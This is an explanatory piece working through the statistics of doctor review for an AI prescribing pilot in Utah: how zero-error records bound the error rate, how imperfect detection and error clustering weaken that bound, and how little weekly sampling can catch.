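Fadul told KSL that the first hundred patients were "really critically important". Suppose doctors review all 100 and find no errors. If the system's true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of 100 correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that probability is about 37 per cent, so a clean record would be unsurprising. Statisticians often look for the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

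(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.03

A record of no errors in 100 cases is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 per cent. For 500 cases, the limit is about 0.6 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate limit.

This assumes that the doctors notice every error. If they notice only a share *d* of them, a case produces a noticed error with probability *d* × *p*, and the limit on *p* grows by a factor of 1/*d*.

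| Share of errors that doctors notice | Limit after 100 clean reviews | Limit after 500 clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Half | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| A quarter | 11.8% | 2.4% |

Reviews that find no errors can't show which row applies, because a doctor who misses errors and a system that makes none produce the same record. Qazi's first trial is a reason not to assume the top row applies. The company could estimate the detection rate by mixing deliberately wrong recommendations into the reviews and intercepting any that a doctor approved. Fadul also mentioned more than 10,000 cases that the company tested beforehand. If those cases had independently verified answers, they could provide much more information about the error rate than 100 live reviews, but KSL reports no error rate for them.

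The cases may not be independent either, because software tends to repeat a mistake with similar patients. Its errors can therefore cluster in a small group. Suppose one patient in 20 has rosacea, which can look like acne. The first 100 patients would include about five of them, and five correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of up to 45 per cent in that group. After 500 patients, there would be about 25 in the group, and even if all 25 decisions were correct, the limit would still be 11 per cent. If the company also changed the software along the way, the earlier reviews would be weaker evidence about the new version.

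Utah set higher numbers of reviews for an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Mello, a professor of health policy and law, describes a plan for doctors to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If doctors noticed every error and found none, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 1.2 per cent after the first 250 reviews and 0.24 per cent after all 1,250. The acne pilot has fewer reviews, even though no doctor has previously prescribed the treatment. However, it covers a much narrower and generally less dangerous set of medicines.

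The consumer group Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that even prescription renewals often require judgement about whether a patient's condition has changed, a laboratory test is overdue or a newly added medicine interacts with the old one. A reviewer who sees only a request and an AI recommendation may see no sign of these problems.

The weekly sample in the acne pilot's last stage serves a different purpose from approving each case, because it can reveal a rise in the error rate but will miss most individual errors. In an invented example, the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, doctors check 20 of them at random, and they notice half the errors they see. A software update then raises the error rate to 2 per cent. The doctors now have about an 18 per cent chance of noticing an error each week, so on average they would take five or six weeks to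 notice the first one. By then, the system would have issued about 110 wrong prescriptions.
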